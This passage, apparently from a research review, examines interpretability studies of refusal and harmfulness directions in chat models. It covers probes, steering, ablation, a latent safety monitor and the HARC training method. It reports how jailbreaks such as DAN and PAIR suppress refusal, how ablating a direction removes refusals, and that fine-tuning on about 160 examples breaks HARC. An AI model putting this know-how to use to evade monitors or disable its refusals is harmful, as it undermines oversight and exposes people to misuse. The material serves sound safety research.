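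In June 2026, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* still used the name "refusal direction" for a direction computed from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, credits the same 2024 method but describes it as contrasting requests the model refuses with requests it complies with.

### The requests that models get wrong

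Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. All the requests were plain instructions without jailbreak wording. The models were chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

They had noticed that a model refused far fewer harmful instructions when they deleted the fixed text that closes the user's turn. Refusal might therefore take shape at those closing tokens, after the model has processed the whole instruction. So they compared two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the full prompt. At each one they found the centre of the refused harmful prompts and the centre of the accepted harmless prompts, then checked which centre the misbehaving prompts were closer to:

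| Prompts | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted | Closer to refused harmful | Closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to accepted harmless | Closer to refused harmful |

The prompts group by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model refused at the second. A single signal that stayed the same at both positions could not produce this change in grouping.

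The harm pattern is quite local, though. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison at neighbouring tokens, averaging over the middle layers. Both misbehaving groups fell on the correct side in every model only at the last instruction token.

They also raised an objection to their own reading of the second position. A model might accept a harmful instruction because it mistakes the instruction for a harmless one. The prompts would then group at the last token of the prompt by how harmful the model judges them to be, even when it is wrong. This would mean that the activations encode a correct judgment at the end of the instruction and a wrong one a few tokens later. That explanation is a little strained, but the clustering doesn't rule it out.

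### Asking the model about harm

Ordinary steering doesn't distinguish harmfulness from refusal, because steering along either direction made all three models refuse harmless instructions. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.1 in Llama 2, but probes with a low cosine can still give highly correlated scores. According to *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, 2025), directions at right angles also aren't necessarily independent under intervention.

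Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task, called reply inversion, in which the two directions should have different effects. They told the model that a user wants to make a cake, asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A chat model might begin a helpful answer with "Certainly", so the task pairs harm with a word of acceptance and harmlessness with a word of refusal.

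| The user wants to make | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| A bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

Adding the harmfulness direction changes the cake answer to "Certainly", although in an ordinary conversation the same direction makes the model refuse. Its effect therefore depends on what the answer means rather than on a fixed set of words. Adding the refusal direction leaves the cake answer at "No" and changes the bomb answer to "No". If it carried the same signal as the harmfulness direction, it would have changed the cake answer to "Certainly" and reinforced "Certainly" as the bomb answer.

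This is the study's best evidence, but it describes a tendency. Zhao and colleagues write that steering along the refusal direction "may not always" reverse the judgment of harm, which is weaker than saying it never does.

Reblitz-Richardson later tried to repeat half of the experiment, with mixed results. Steering with a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 23% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The Llama result then failed a stricter test against random directions of the same length, in which the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe". The causal claim in that paper therefore depends on one Qwen model.

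### Is "No" a refusal?

A reader of the study's online summary argued that a model that replies "No" in this task has answered the question, whereas refusing means declining to answer. On this view, if steering with the refusal direction produces "No", it has failed to produce a refusal, which perhaps undermines the claim that the direction mediates refusal at all.

The researchers agreed that the "refusal rate" in their chart for this task measured only how often the model answered "No". They said the direction's name describes its function, because steering along it makes a model produce words that express refusal in the given context. Producing such words may be shallower than deciding to decline. They also said that without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", the model may sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer with something like "No".

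The two directions still differ, but the exchange gives reason to doubt that the "refusal" direction represents refusal. It may instead push the model towards negative opening words, which would explain the cake and bomb answers as well as ordinary refusals that begin with "Sorry" or "I cannot".

The bomb answer's change to "No" could also mean that the refusal direction lowered the model's judgment of harm, because "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request in this task. That seems unlikely, given that the same direction makes a model refuse to help with a cake, but swapping the two answer words would test it directly. If "No" meant harmful and "Certainly" meant harmless, a direction that lowered judged harm would change the bomb answer to "Certainly", while one that merely favoured negative words would leave it at "No".

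### A monitor that reads the instruction

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness reading to build a monitor called Latent Guard, which flags a request if its activation at the last instruction token is closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for moderation, on jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates, and on the two groups of plain requests that models get wrong.

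Latent Guard performed about as well as Llama Guard or better. The largest reported gap was on persuasion attacks against Qwen2, where Latent Guard was 75% accurate and Llama Guard 17.8%. Accuracy on jailbreaks alone is only a hit rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. But Latent Guard did particularly well on harmless requests that the model had refused. A monitor that flagged everything would misclassify these, as would one that detected refusal instead of harmfulness.

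For some jailbreaks, activations at the instruction token stayed on the harmful side while the refusal score fell. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these attacks suppress refusal without changing how the model represents the request's harmfulness.

They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, and the harmfulness signal barely changed. This is useful discriminant evidence because the training reversed the models' refusals while the requests stayed the same, so a harmfulness score that actually measured refusal should have dropped. But they make the same claim about the refusal signal on the project's web page. If so, the "refusal" score no longer tracked refusal in those models.

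### Concept or position?

Zhao and colleagues' study meets two requirements of a discriminant test that many probe papers don't try to meet. It includes harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses, and it finds an intervention in which the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. It doesn't establish whether the two scores still correlate within each of the four groups (harmful or harmless, refused or accepted), and it measures each concept with only one method.

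The larger weakness is that the study measures each concept at a different token position, so concept and position vary together. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is like measuring anxiety only by interview and ambition only by questionnaire.

The last instruction token is often the word that names the object of the request, such as "bomb" or "cake". A score read at that token could partly reflect this single word rather than the meaning of the whole request.

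Reblitz-Richardson's results for GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, show how much token position can change the measured similarity between harmfulness and refusal. The cosine between the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction at a later token was 0.16, which looks like a clear separation. When both directions were taken from the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977. The paper discounts the higher figure because the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts. That is a good reason, but the lower figure needs the same caution, because the change of position could have produced much of the drop.

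Directions measured at different token positions may also easily end up nearly orthogonal. In four models, Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the token just before the reply vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at ordinary content tokens in three of those models. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that low cosines between moral content and the decision to refuse are expected given the architecture. The same presumably applies to harmfulness at the instruction token.

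Two other papers from 2026 found low cosine similarities without fully avoiding the problem. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) compared harmfulness directions with directions that separate successful attacks from failed ones. The attack labels are an improvement because they depend on what the model did, but the two sets of directions still come from different positions. The paper's description of the two concepts as "partially distinct" seems about right.

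*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compared a multilingual model's harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies refusal. The cosine between them did not exceed 0.10 at any layer. However, harmful and harmless prompts were at most 0.95 standard deviations apart along the harm direction. With separation this weak, the cosine could be low simply because the harm direction is noisy.

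In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (July 2026) reported no steerable refusal direction distinct from harm in the Qwen family, though SmolLM2 was a counterexample. Kwon also withdrew an earlier claim that refusal was a separate feature.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between models rather than methods. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgments, copied parts of the activations from one request in each pair to the other, and measured how much the refusal and judgment scores changed. In OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, copying 16 directions of moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo 3 seems to depend on harm and little else in the model's moral content,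 though with so few pairs, a confidence interval for the contrast included zero. In Llama 3.1, copying moral content at a comparable depth reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment.

Ablating the refusal direction fits the same pattern. In Llama, it lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions hardly changed it. In OLMo, accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. Moral judgment is broader than harmfulness, so this doesn't test Zhao and colleagues' claim directly, but it suggests that two readouts could separate well in one model and poorly in another.

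### Two concepts at two positions

Reading both concepts at both positions would test whether position alone explains the difference between harmfulness and refusal. Position alone couldn't explain it if harmfulness at one position resembled harmfulness at the other more than it resembled refusal.

*HARC* takes the usual harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt, then finds a second pair by averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The second harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless replies. The second refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful replies to the same requests, with the harmful replies produced by ablating the original refusal direction. Because the requests are the same on both sides, this contrast isolates refusal much better than the usual one.

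At layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, directions for the same concept stayed aligned across positions, while directions for different concepts were nearly at right angles. This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske's comparisons require. At layer 12, all four directions lay roughly along one axis, so a team measuring at that layer would have reached the opposite conclusion. The paper reports a similar structure in five model families.

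The way the paper built the directions weakens this evidence. Ablating the original refusal direction produced the harmful replies, so subtracting their activations from those of refusals may recover the original direction, and some agreement between the two refusal directions could be automatic. The two reply directions also both use the mean for harmful replies, one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. If the means for harmful replies, harmless replies and refusals were all equally far apart, as for three unrelated classes, the cosine between the reply directions would be −0.5, so right angles don't show that the concepts are independent.

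*HARC* also tested where successful jailbreaks fall along the two prompt directions. A persona attack called DAN left harmfulness high and refusal low, much as Zhao and colleagues had found for some attacks. PAIR, which rewrites a request until it works, left harmfulness low and refusal high. The models complied with these PAIR prompts, so a monitor using the "refusal" score would have wrongly predicted refusals. The two scores differ on these prompts, but that doesn't make the "refusal" score a good measure of refusal.

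### Training the two together

The main purpose of *HARC* is to remove the gap between the two concepts. Its reasoning is that attacks succeed by suppressing one signal while the other stays active, so a model should be safer if both always rise together. For each prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the matching value for refusal at the later token. The training penalties are

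$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0, m-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m-p_{\text{ref}}),$$
$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $m$ is a margin. Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and a harmful request has values of 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.4, so training pushes the refusal value up. Similar penalties apply to the reply, and further terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its ordinary answers close to those of the original model.

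After training, the cosine between the two prompt directions rose in the layers that *HARC* had targeted and stayed high in the layers after them, while earlier layers changed little. The model's behaviour improved as well:

| | Attack success, four jailbreaks | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 15.7% | 23.9% |
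| Llama, *HARC* | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, *HARC* | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Average scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. The ordinary fine-tuning used for comparison had the same prompts and refusals, so the extra penalties probably account for most of the drop in over-refusal. *HARC* did much less against CodeAttack, which hides a request in computer code. It reduced attack success on Llama only from 35% to 29%, apparently because those prompts activated neither direction to begin with.

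The penalties never use a label for refusal, and they train both the refusal score and the harmfulness score to be high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones. This pushes the refusal score towards being a second harmfulness score. Two monitors that gave partly separate evidence on the original model could give nearly the same evidence after training, even though the model had become safer.

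A higher correlation between the scores wouldn't prove this by itself, because the harm and refusal labels also agree more often in the trained model. Researchers would have to compare the scores within the four groups before and after training, which *HARC* doesn't do.

A probe's discriminant validity therefore holds only for a particular layer of a particular model, and fine-tuning can raise or lower it. An attacker who can train the weights can also break *HARC*'s protection with only about 160 harmful examples. A team that fine-tunes a model has to retest its probes on requests that the new model gets wrong, which are harder to find when the training has worked well.

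## Is refusal one thing or several?

Chatbots decline to help build bombs, but they also decline to describe their childhood, transcribe a recording they can't hear, or name the author of a novel that doesn't exist. If all these refusals share one internal signal, a probe trained on one kind should detect the others. If each kind has its own signal, then treating them as one thing because they share the name "refusal" is Thorndike's jingle fallacy.

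### Eleven sets of prompts

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 sets of prompts in chat versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen. Six sets contain requests that raise safety or policy concerns, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two contain requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last set comes from XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark. For each set, they averaged the model's activations on 32 prompts that call for a refusal and subtracted the average for 32 harmless prompts.

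In Gemma, the cosines between the 11 directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Joad and colleagues describe 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, although only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range and the median is 0.57. The directions differ by more than sampling noise would explain, since directions from separate samples of the same set had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99.

A cosine near 0.5 is weak evidence of overlap here. Ten of the 11 sets share one pool of harmless prompts, and if the means of two refusal groups and the harmless pool are equally far apart, the cosine is 0.5 whatever the prompts have in common. Differences from 0.5 are more useful. If two directions have the same length $d$ and a cosine of $c$, the means of the two refusal groups are $d\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart. Hate speech and help with crimes have a cosine of 0.92, so by this formula they are 0.4 times as far from each other as from the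 harmless prompts. General safety prompts and incomplete requests have a cosine of 0.13, so they are 1.3 times as far. In Gemma, refusals of unsafe requests therefore seem to lie close together, with refusals of incomplete requests elsewhere.

The prompts also differ in topic, which could produce some of this structure. A language model labelled the topics, and every set covered many of them, with politics and law appearing in all 11 sets. Topic is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though sets from different benchmarks can still differ in length and phrasing.

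### Why strong steering gives the same refusal rate

Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Without steering, the model had refused half of each kind. At the steering strength they chose for Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% on both harmful and harmless prompts. They conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses and differ mainly in how it refuses.

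However, directions have little room to differ when a model refuses almost everything, and Joad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the near-identical rates are the limit at high strength. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 38% of harmless prompts with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, and 82% with the direction for unqualified advice. Part of this gap may be due to the strength used, since at a third of that strength the advice direction gave 94% refusals on harmful prompts and 29% on harmless ones, a trade-off much like that of the other directions. The evidence that the directions have a similar trade-off is therefore better than the evidence that they have equal effects. The direction for incomplete requests is an exception even to the similar trade-off, since it hardly changed Qwen's refusal rate at the strength tested.

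Different directions can produce the same refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along some direction $g$ exceeds 30. One researcher's direction has a cosine of 0.7 with $g$, and another's has a cosine of 0.9. If a harmless prompt starts at 0, adding 100 units of the first direction raises the component to 70, and adding 100 units of the second raises it to 90, so the model refuses both times. The parts of the two directions orthogonal to $g$ may be entirely different and may affect only the wording of the refusal.

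Ablation is a stricter test of whether two directions are interchangeable, because it can't remove more than an activation contains. If a refused prompt has the activation $80g$, ablating a direction with cosine $c$ to $g$ leaves a component of $80(1-c^2)$ along $g$. This is 41 for the first direction, so the model still refuses, and 15 for the second, so it answers.

The real directions were far from interchangeable by this test. Joad and colleagues ablated each one and measured what share of a varied collection of refusals disappeared. In Gemma, no direction from a single set removed more than 14%, while in Qwen the share ranged from 1% to 74%. They report that a direction from mixed sources removed 70% to 87%, depending on the model, and take this as evidence of a common core.

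The appendix makes that conclusion less secure. The same high figures came from the best of several ways of choosing prompts, and an even mixture of the 11 sets averaged only 27% to 46%. In Gemma, two directions derived from WildGuardMix prompts removed 2% and 76% of refusals. The choice of prompts within one source can therefore matter as much as the kind of refusal, so an uneven ablation result doesn't by itself show that there are separate mechanisms.

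### How the model refuses

The wording of refusals separates the directions better than the refusal rate does, at least in Gemma. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma on harmful prompts that it already refused. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all 25 replies cited the model's own nature or limits. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% cited confusion. Directions from the safety sets mostly produced refusals that cited harm or illegality. The pattern was less consistent in Llama and Qwen. In Qwen, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person mostly produced refusals on safety grounds (64%).

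To test whether topic explained the wording of refusals, researchers rewrote prompts to keep the same topic but invite a different kind of refusal. Directions from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities raised refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites produced increases of only 4 to 7, and two produced none. The style of refusal is thus partly separable from the topic, but only one of the six results is large.

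Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to look for features shared across the sets. For each set, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for every set. They describe a reusable core plus a tail of specialised features, such as those for legal disclaimers. Steering with the ten highest-ranked features also increased refusals, while steering with random features had a much weaker effect.

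The core is probably smaller than estimated. Every set is compared with the same pool of harmless prompts, so a feature that is rarely active on that pool can rank highly for all of them. Because the features are sparse, lists of 1,000 may also include many that barely distinguish the two groups. A shared feature also doesn't necessarily have a stable meaning. A language model labelled one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" when given prompts about crime, but its label for the same feature was closer to requests with missing input when given the combined data.

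Whether these directions count as one thing or several depends on what they are used for. A developer who wants a model to refuse more often could use almost any of them at high strength, but an operator who wants a monitor to identify why a model refused couldn't use them interchangeably.

### Refusing for safety and for lack of knowledge

Three studies compared safety refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge, and their cosines range from about 0.05 to 0.79.

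In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan found that the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals (declining questions the model can't answer) had an average cosine of 0.049 across the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with a maximum of 0.183. Ablating the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, but knowledge refusals remained about as frequent (82% before, 88% after). The reverse test is less informative because ablating the knowledge direction had only a weak effect on knowledge refusals.

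*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses pairs of prompts that share a template. For knowledge, a question about a real novel becomes one about an invented novel. For ambiguity, a clear question becomes ambiguous, and for safety, a harmful instruction becomes harmless. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the cosine was 0.19 between the knowledge and safety directions, 0.16 between knowledge and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety.

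Despite these low cosines, steering along the direction for one kind of refusal often changed another kind. Subtracting the safety direction led the model to invent an actress for a fictional character it had previously failed to recognise. Steering along the knowledge or safety direction affected both other kinds of refusal, while steering along the ambiguity direction affected only one other kind, refusals for lack of knowledge.

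Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 groups of four prompts, with the same topic and format within each group. For example, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for the private number of a real person. Each is paired with a similar request that the model should answer. They kept only groups in which all six test models refused and answered as intended. The cosine similarity between the knowledge and safety refusal directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest.

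They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction halfway between the two. For two unit vectors with cosine $c$, this fraction is always $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, so it adds no evidence of sharing beyond the cosine. It would be 0.71 even for two directions at right angles.

Their probes transferred better in one direction than the other. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A monitor trained on "I don't know" responses would therefore miss many safety refusals, despite the high cosine similarity. Some of the difference could come from where the probes' cutoffs fall.

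The choice of layer explains only part of the disagreement. Aaliyan's highest cosine at any layer is far below the values that Son and colleagues found, and theirs stayed fairly high after the peak. Differences in the prompts probably matter more. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared refusal part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length $k$ that reflects its own prompts. The cosine is then

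$$c = \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

The cosine is 0.2 with $k=2$ and 0.8 with $k=0.5$, although the shared part is identical. Itai and colleagues matched the two sides of each pair but took the different kinds of refusal from different datasets, so more unrelated content can affect the directions. Matching across kinds removes much of that content but can artificially raise the cosine. If both refusals replace a public target with an obscure or private one, the two directions share that edit as well as any refusal signal. The true overlap may therefore lie between the published extremes.

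The same model helps explain how two directions with a cosine of only 0.2 can each affect both kinds of refusal. Each would have a cosine of 0.45 with the part they share, which is enough for strong steering along either one to change both behaviours. Ablating one direction would remove only a fifth of the shared part, so a null result like Aaliyan's is weak evidence against a small overlap. But it is evidence against both kinds of refusal depending on one dominant direction.

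The knowledge direction may represent something narrower than a lack of knowledge. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for refusals due to lack of knowledge in a small Qwen3 model appeared to detect a stock opening about the model's knowledge cutoff. The difference of means also reflected the topic and how current the question was.

### Refusing harmless requests

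Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B with tasks such as translating alarming sentences or analysing their sentiment. The directions for refusals of harmful requests and for over-refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at one middle layer. Over-refused prompts lay close to answered prompts for the same task, and the direction between them varied by task. Ablating the usual refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than it reduced over-refusals.

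Both directions start from the average answered harmless prompt, but 0.5 is the wrong cosine to expect because the directions may differ greatly in length. If refused harmful prompts are equally far from the refused and the answered harmless prompts, the expected cosine is half the ratio of the shorter direction to the longer. An over-refusal direction a fifth as long as the harmful one would give only 0.1. The reported 0.41 could therefore indicate real overlap, but it could also reflect the mix of tasks, since some tasks may be more common among the refused prompts than among the answered ones.

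In an appendix, Joad and colleagues report a cleaner comparison of two refusal directions. One is the difference between refused and accepted harmful prompts, and the other is the corresponding difference for harmless prompts. Each contrast holds harmfulness constant, and the two have no group in common. If refusal were a single thing, the directions should nearly coincide, but their average cosine was 0.28. Correcting for unstable estimates raises it only to about a third.

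This complicates the formula for the refusal part of a harmful-minus-harmless direction, because the formula averages these two contrasts. In Gemma, the average would combine two rather different directions, so a probe based on it might not detect either kind of refusal very well.

### Prompts about the model, impossible questions and disclosures of distress

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared two refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B, one for harmful requests and one for questions such as "What is your system prompt?" Both directions used the same neutral prompts as a baseline, and their cosine similarity was 0.252. To check that the shared baseline didn't cause this result, they trained a classifier to separate the two kinds of prompt directly. It separated them perfectly, and the neutral prompts fell almost exactly midway between them.

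That control shows that the two kinds of prompt differ, but three unrelated classes would give the same result. If three classes are equally far apart, the third always projects onto the midpoint of the line between the other two. A classifier could also separate drug synthesis from system prompts by topic alone.

The interventions are better evidence. Switching off SAE features linked to harmful prompts cut refusals of those prompts from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Switching off features linked to questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful prompts at 95%. However, much of the drop to 35% came from the model giving evasive answers instead of formal refusals, and it disclosed little more than before.

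Adding the harmful direction to questions about the model also changed the wording of the responses, though the model mostly kept refusing. Words about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions of the same size. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect. Khindkar and Povarova fitted the directions to ten prompts per category and tested this change on ten more, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

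Some questions, such as the cotangent of −540°, have no valid answer. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found directions in 11 models that separated answerable maths and code questions from impossible ones with an average AUROC of 0.939. After they removed the main directions of variation among answerable prompts, the average cosine with the safety refusal direction was 0.087. In the full activation space, the average was 0.240 and one case was 0.781, so whether the two directions look distinct depends partly on the subspace.

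These models often answered the impossible questions anyway, so the first direction represents recognising the problem rather than refusing. Du and Hu built another direction from replies in which the model noted the problem and replies in which it didn't. This direction had a cosine of 0.40 with the recognition direction and only 0.08 with the safety-refusal direction. The result is good evidence that noticing an impossible question differs from refusing a harmful one, but it doesn't compare two kinds of refusal, because the data contained essentially no plain refusals of impossible questions.

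In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found much more sharing in models' replies to people who disclosed suicidal thoughts, where refusal can itself be a failure. They derived a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide. In Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, this direction predicted which disclosures the model would refuse, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.93. On sets enriched with refusals, ablating it reduced Llama's refusal rate from 30–39% to below 1%. Explicit refusals nearly disappeared in Phi-4-mini too, but many deferrals and generic replies remained.

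With fewer refusals, the share of replies with at least one flagged risk rose in five of the six comparisons, and both models mentioned the risk of suicide less often. A response protocol developed with clinicians reduced refusals among the models that refused most and also lowered the measured risks. The two interventions look similar if you only count refusals, but they had opposite effects on the quality of the replies.

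| Study | What it compares with safety refusal | Models and design | Cosine | Result of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | Several kinds, across 11 prompt sets | Three models; mostly one harmless pool | −0.06 to 0.92 | Strong steering mostly gives similar refusal rates; ablation is uneven |
| Aaliyan | Lack of knowledge | Llama, with checks on Qwen and Gemma; contrasting prompt pairs | 0.049 on average | Ablating the safety direction leaves the other kind intact |
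| Itai and colleagues | Lack of knowledge, ambiguity | Qwen and Llama; pairs matched within each kind | 0.09 and 0.19 | Steering on one kind can change another, unequally |
| Son and colleagues | Lack of knowledge | Six models; prompts matched across kinds | 0.70 to 0.79 at the peak | Either direction generally increases both kinds |
| Maskey and colleagues | Over-refusal | Llama; shared answered prompts | 0.41 | Ablation reduces harmful refusals more |
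| Khindkar and Povarova | Questions about the model | Gemma; shared neutral prompts | 0.252 | Feature ablation is selective; steering changes wording |
| Du and Hu | Impossible questions | 11 models; matched maths and code questions | 0.087, or 0.240 in the full space | Steering on recognition changes how models handle these questions |
| Goel and colleagues | Disclosures of suicidal thoughts | Two models; ordinary refusal direction | None reported | Ablation nearly ends explicit refusals |

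The size of the cosine is a poor predictor of an intervention's effects. Itai and colleagues found effects across kinds of refusal at a cosine of 0.19, while Khindkar and Povarova found largely selective effects at 0.252. However, Itai and colleagues added and subtracted whole directions, while Khindkar and Povarova switched off chosen features.

### Directions at right angles can still interact

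Two directions with a cosine of zero can still affect each other. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (3, 4). Ablating the first coordinate beforehand changes the activation to (0, 1), which the next layer leaves unchanged, so the second coordinate ends at 1 instead of 4.

Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to find a new refusal direction orthogonal to the usual difference-of-means direction, which Arditi and colleagues had introduced. Ablating either direction weakened the other's presence in later layers.

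The study therefore proposed a stricter criterion called representational independence. Let $h_\ell$ be the activation at layer $\ell$, and let $h_\ell^{(-v)}$ be the activation at that layer when the researcher ablates $v$ throughout the model. Directions $r$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer under study,

$$\cos(h_\ell, r) = \cos(h_\ell^{(-v)}, r) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h_\ell, v) = \cos(h_\ell^{(-r)}, v).$$

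In the small example, the first coordinate influences the second through the next layer, so the pair fails the independence test. Exact equality is unrealistic in a large model, so the optimisation penalised differences between the two sides instead. It found several directions that barely affected one another but could each change refusals. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, ablating more of these directions together had a larger effect, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the usual single direction.

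All of these directions concern refusals of harmful requests, so the model may use several mechanisms for one kind of refusal, as well as different mechanisms for different kinds. Optimisation may find directions that can change behaviour but that the model rarely uses. To address this risk, Wollschläger showed that changing the prompt alone could weaken one of these directions.

But representational independence doesn't establish discriminant validity. Two directions can have separate effects and still both score high on every harmful request that the model refuses.

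## Are harmfulness, toxicity and social bias read separately?

Researchers label a wide range of requests "harmful". Requests for a fake job advert, a stranger's home address and a bomb recipe have little in common except that someone could get hurt. A probe measures harmfulness only if the model's activations share a signal across such requests, and if that signal is distinct from toxicity and social bias.

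### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They trained each probe to separate ten harmful prompts from ten prompts in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The probes used the output of the attention step in Llama 3.1 8B, and their AUROC on held-out data averaged about 0.97.

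To find out how many directions the 55 probes really use, they put the weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. Each $\sigma_k^2$ is the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions, $K$, that together hold at least a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

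$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2).$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, the effective rank was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last. If 55 vectors have equal lengths and every pair has a cosine of $c$, the main direction accounts for $(1+54c)/55$ of their total squared length. A share of 0.95 therefore requires a cosine of about 0.95, far above the 0.5 expected for equally spaced classes with a shared baseline.

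Even with a rank of 1, the model may represent different harms differently. Suppose ordinary instructions average (0, 0), weapons requests (10, 1) and scam requests (10, −1). The weapons and scam directions have a cosine of 0.98, and one direction accounts for 99% of their squared length. The second coordinate can still separate weapons from scams perfectly if it varies little within each class. The first coordinate could reflect any difference between these harmful questions and Alpaca's instructions, such as phrasing, rather than harmfulness.

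The words that raised the probes' scores most suggest that the scores partly reflect phrasing or something equally incidental. Shah and colleagues scored the words in 300 passages from a toxicity dataset. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, among them "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". The top ten for the racial hate probe at layer 19 included "quantify", "better" and "than", but no slurs. Clustering the probes' weight vectors also didn't recover the dataset's broader categories of harm, with agreement averaging 0.0003, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

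So these 55 probes look like roughly the same probe, and it doesn't detect harmfulness very well. Average accuracy was 65% on school maths problems and harmful requests from another benchmark. After Shah and colleagues ablated the first probes' directions, newly trained probes were still about 87% accurate on the original kind of data, so the main direction doesn't contain all the information that separates the classes.

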